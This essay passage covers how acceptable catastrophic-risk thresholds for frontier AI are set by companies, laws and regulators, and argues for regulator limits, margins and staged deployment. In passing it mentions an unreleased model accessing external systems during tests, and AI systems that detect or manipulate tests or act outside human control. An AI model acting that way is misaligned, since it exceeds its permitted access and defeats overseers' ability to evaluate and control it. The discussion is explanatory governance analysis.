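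The last difficulty they raise is that people disagree about how much to value future generations and how cautious to be. As they recognise, this is a weak reason to avoid risk thresholds, because companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

### Fixing a failure rate in advance

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most companies still use capability thresholds. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards. Many leave no safety margin for testing errors or safeguard failures. Companies also tend to judge each kind of risk separately. A model with four independent 2% risks of catastrophe could therefore pass a 2.5% limit on each, although its total risk would be 7.8%.

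Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority choose the acceptable failure rate and the conditions the system has to handle before anyone tests it. For an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, these conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. A tester would then sample the system's behaviour under those conditions and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would get a certificate only if that bound was no higher than the acceptable rate.

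Levy and Perl compare the authority's choice to setting a speed limit. Engineers can estimate how many people will die at each speed, but those estimates don't determine how many deaths are acceptable. The authority, rather than the developer, would choose the acceptable rate and publish its reasons, which people affected by the system could challenge. Levy and Perl say the authority must be able to defend its choice to those people, but they don't say how it should choose.

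The measurement is less convincing for very rare failures. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for their braking example. Under the statistical inequality they use, confirming such a rate with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion samples, even if none of them revealed a failure. In one comparison with exact results, the method's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for a failure rate of about 5%, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

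The method also leaves out deliberate attacks and conditions the authority did not specify, so it suits scattered errors better than a shared catastrophe. For catastrophic risks, an authority could still adopt the first half of the proposal by setting and publishing the acceptable probability in advance. It could then rely on expert judgement to estimate the actual probability.

### How companies decide

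Under Anthropic's policy, in force since July, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and may go ahead. The company recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't say what increase counts as significant. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case depends heavily on risks that other developers' systems already pose, its board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

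Outside experts must review a report if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers models that can largely automate AI research and its public version omits important information. These experts can publish their criticisms. People who would bear the risk have no formal role.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an internal body decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will deploy the model, and what other public models can already do. The framework sets no maximum probability of harm, and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes some of the latest changes but criticises the limited external accountability.

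OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it aims to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company judges for itself what is sufficient. According to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), it had previously said that it would not release any model it rated above "medium risk", but dropped that limit in April 2025.

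More recently OpenAI has become stricter. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company was also preparing a new version of its framework. The pause may well have been wise, but a company that sets its own threshold can loosen it as well as tighten it, and the public has no say in either decision.

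### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the companies' own policies in some respects. Developers who follow it must apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. Developers must also give their reasons for releasing a model and, under certain conditions, involve independent assessors. They can use ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of stating a probability.

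California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's will do the same from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties are useful, but none caps the probability of a catastrophe. If auditors only check a developer against its own framework, they can find that it broke its rules but not that the rules allow too much risk.

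OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements. In its announcement (2026), the company named California's law and the EU code and said the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

| Policy or law | Who decides what is acceptable | Maximum probability of catastrophe | Role of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
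| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Not stated | None |
| Google | Internal governance body | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI | The company | Not stated | None |
| EU code | The developer, sometimes with outside assessors | Not stated | None directly |
| California and New York laws | The developer | Not stated | Can read the published framework |
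| Illinois law | The developer, with yearly audits from 2028 | Not stated | Can read the published framework |

### The most risk-tolerant developer

Even if every developer chose its threshold carefully, the public's exposure would depend on the highest threshold rather than the average. Suppose four developers can each build a similar system with a 15% risk of a shared catastrophe. They all accept the values in the deployment example, but their risk functions are √p, p, p² and p³, so their thresholds are 19%, 10%, 5.1% and 3.5%, respectively. The developer with the 19% threshold releases its system while the other three hold theirs back, and everyone faces the 15% risk, including those three developers.

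In general, if developer i has a threshold of tᵢ, somebody will release a system with risk x whenever

x ≤ max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Only the highest threshold matters, and it tends to rise with the number of developers. If each developer's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20%, the highest will average 10% with one developer, 16% with four and 18% with ten. The public's exposure therefore grows even though the typical developer accepts no more risk than before.

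Mistaken estimates have a similar effect. Suppose five developers each have a threshold of 5.1% and the true risk is 8%. If each has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February because of a related problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong case for safety, or if all its relevant competitors have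 strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't promise to.

This argument can be sound. Suppose a rival will impose a 15% risk whatever Anthropic does, but Anthropic could reduce that to 12% by staying at the frontier and making safeguards cheaper for everyone. Releasing a system that carried its own independent risk of up to 3.4% would leave the world no worse off. But every developer can say something similar about its rivals, and has a commercial interest in believing it. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

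The other companies' policies allow the same reasoning. Google counts weak safeguards on comparable public models as a reason to think its own release would add little risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). A bold developer can therefore expose people to its own system and also give more cautious developers a reason to lower their standards.

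Comparing each model with those already on the market also lets the total risk rise gradually. If each release adds an independent risk of 0.5%, no single release looks alarming, but the total after eleven is 5.4%. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to boiling a frog slowly. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

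A developer that counts only the risk it adds should also count only the benefit it adds. If the first system has already raised the value of life from 90 to 100 and a second would raise it to 101, the second system's benefit justifies an added risk of about 1% for a risk-neutral person and 0.5% for someone with r(p) = p². A developer that compares its small added risk with the full benefits of advanced AI counts benefits that people would have without its system.

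### Limits agreed between companies

An agreement between developers could stop the one most willing to take risks from setting the level of risk for everyone. In a recent statement on AI policy, OpenAI promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". In November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but criticised the proposed measure of ability as easy to game.

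Under this proposal, the companies would still set the limit themselves, by agreement, although they disagree about how to measure capability. If every developer joined, the highest threshold would no longer automatically become the effective limit, but any developer that stayed out could ignore the agreement. The limit would still reflect the companies' own attitudes to risk and their estimates of the benefits, which they all have an interest in rating highly.

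### A regulator's threshold

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* explains that government agencies in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. Companies then have to show that they meet the standard, and inspectors check. Setting one limit for all developers is the most direct way to keep the boldest one from determining how much risk the public faces.

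A risk limit works only if it covers the industry as a whole. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the total risk below 5.1% and expects five developers to release systems with independent risks. Each system may then carry a risk of only about 1%. If the regulator gave every developer a limit of 5.1%, the total could reach 23%. The US space industry faced a small version of this problem when its regulator replaced separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly the sum of the old ones.

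A regulator would also need enough expertise to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps to make her own. She can't bind developers abroad, so a less cautious company in another country could still expose her public to a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom, but until they do, a national threshold offers only partial protection.

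A regulator who sets thresholds still has to decide which attitude to risk to use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) suggests setting thresholds through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders. That would give affected people more influence than any of the company policies do, but the participants would still need a way to combine conflicting attitudes.

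The British two-limit system seems better than a single limit. A regulator could forbid any risk above, say, 5.8%, the average of the risk functions in the earlier example population, and require developers to reduce smaller risks as far as reasonably practicable. The upper limit would then matter less, because a developer that could halve a 5% risk at little expense would have to do so whatever the public's attitude to risk was.

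### Published reasons

As long as no regulator sets a threshold, developers could at least explain the ones they use. Anthropic's reports and the EU code already require reasons for going ahead. A useful explanation would give the estimated probability of catastrophe, the values placed on the benefits and the possible loss, and the attitude to risk. In the deployment example, a developer might publish an estimated risk of 4% and acknowledge that someone with r(p) = p² would accept it but someone with r(p) = p³ would not. Readers could then see whether they disagreed with the estimate, the hoped-for benefits or the willingness to take the risk.

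Some developers prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these work best for mature technologies with well-understood hazards. For AI, a polished argument may create false confidence because it can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Outside reviewers can reduce this problem if they see the full evidence and can publish what they find.

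Publishing an explanation takes little effort and would expose weak reasoning. But people can't avoid a risk they would refuse just by reading that a company is taking it. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, a chooser who doesn't know people's risk attitudes should be as cautious as is reasonable, and the choice needs a justification that those people could accept. A published explanation may not meet that standard.

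### A margin for unknown attitudes

The safety margin in the EU code covers uncertainty about the system, including how well its safeguards work. A regulator could add a separate margin for uncertainty about the public's risk attitudes, such as the reduction from 10% to 4% that Buchak's limit implies in the deployment example.

Keeping the two margins separate makes them easier to revise. Suppose the true risk may be twice the central estimate. With a threshold of 4%, the regulator allows systems with a central estimate of up to 2%. If better tests remove the doubt about the estimate, she can allow 4%. If a good survey shows instead that almost everyone is risk-neutral, she can raise the threshold to 10% and allow a central estimate of 5%. With a single unexplained limit of 2%, it would be unclear which kind of evidence could change it.

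The margin can also leave people worse off. If the central estimate of 3% is exactly right, the 2% limit blocks a system worth 97 to a risk-neutral person and leaves that person with 90. Raman and colleagues prefer to err on the side of safety and adopt "good, not perfect" thresholds while data is scarce. That is reasonable when the delay is short and the possible loss is permanent, but it is harder to defend if the margin stays in place for years because nobody has tried to learn how much risk the public would accept.

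### Staged and reversible deployment

A developer may be able to change the gamble instead of choosing a threshold for it. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a catastrophe if everyone used it, and the developer first runs a limited trial. If the flaw exists, it has a 4% chance of causing the catastrophe during the trial. If it exists but doesn't cause the catastrophe then, testers have an 80% chance of finding it and withdrawing the system, leaving life at 90.

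The total risk of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 1.2%, made up of 0.2% during the trial and just under 1% from flaws that testers miss. The chance of getting 100 stays at 95%, and the chance of getting 90 is 3.8%.

| Attitude | Hold back | Release to everyone | Limited trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 90 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| r(p) = p | 90 | 95 | 98.5 |
| r(p) = p² | 90 | 90.3 | 96.9 |
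| r(p) = p³ | 90 | 85.7 | 95.5 |

Everyone in the table prefers the trial to both alternatives, so the regulator doesn't need to know how many people hold each attitude. Even the person with r(p) = p³, who would refuse an immediate release, would accept the trial if testers had at least a 36% chance of finding the flaw. The example ignores the harm from delay, which would matter most to people who are already dying. But the harm from a short trial's delay would have to be very large to change the bold person's choice, and much larger to change anyone else's.

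The advantage depends on the flaw becoming apparent before it does irreversible harm. A small trial offers little protection against a system that could cause a global catastrophe from a single computer, or one that behaves well only during testing. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If testers had no chance of finding the flaw, the cautious person would face the original 5% risk.

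The developer must also be able to withdraw the system. A company can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model, it can't recall every copy. A regulator should therefore require stronger evidence before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model online.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. Google requires approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, and Anthropic covers some internal models in its risk reports. If a model could cause a catastrophe by acting outside human control, employees who use it for research may expose everyone to that risk before the model is released.

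Competition makes staged deployment harder to sustain. If one company spends six months on a trial while another releases a similar system to everyone immediately, the public still faces the full 5% risk. A regulator could require all developers to run trials and keep the ability to withdraw their systems. The regulator would have to judge whether the trials could find the flaws, but would not first need to determine how cautious the public is.
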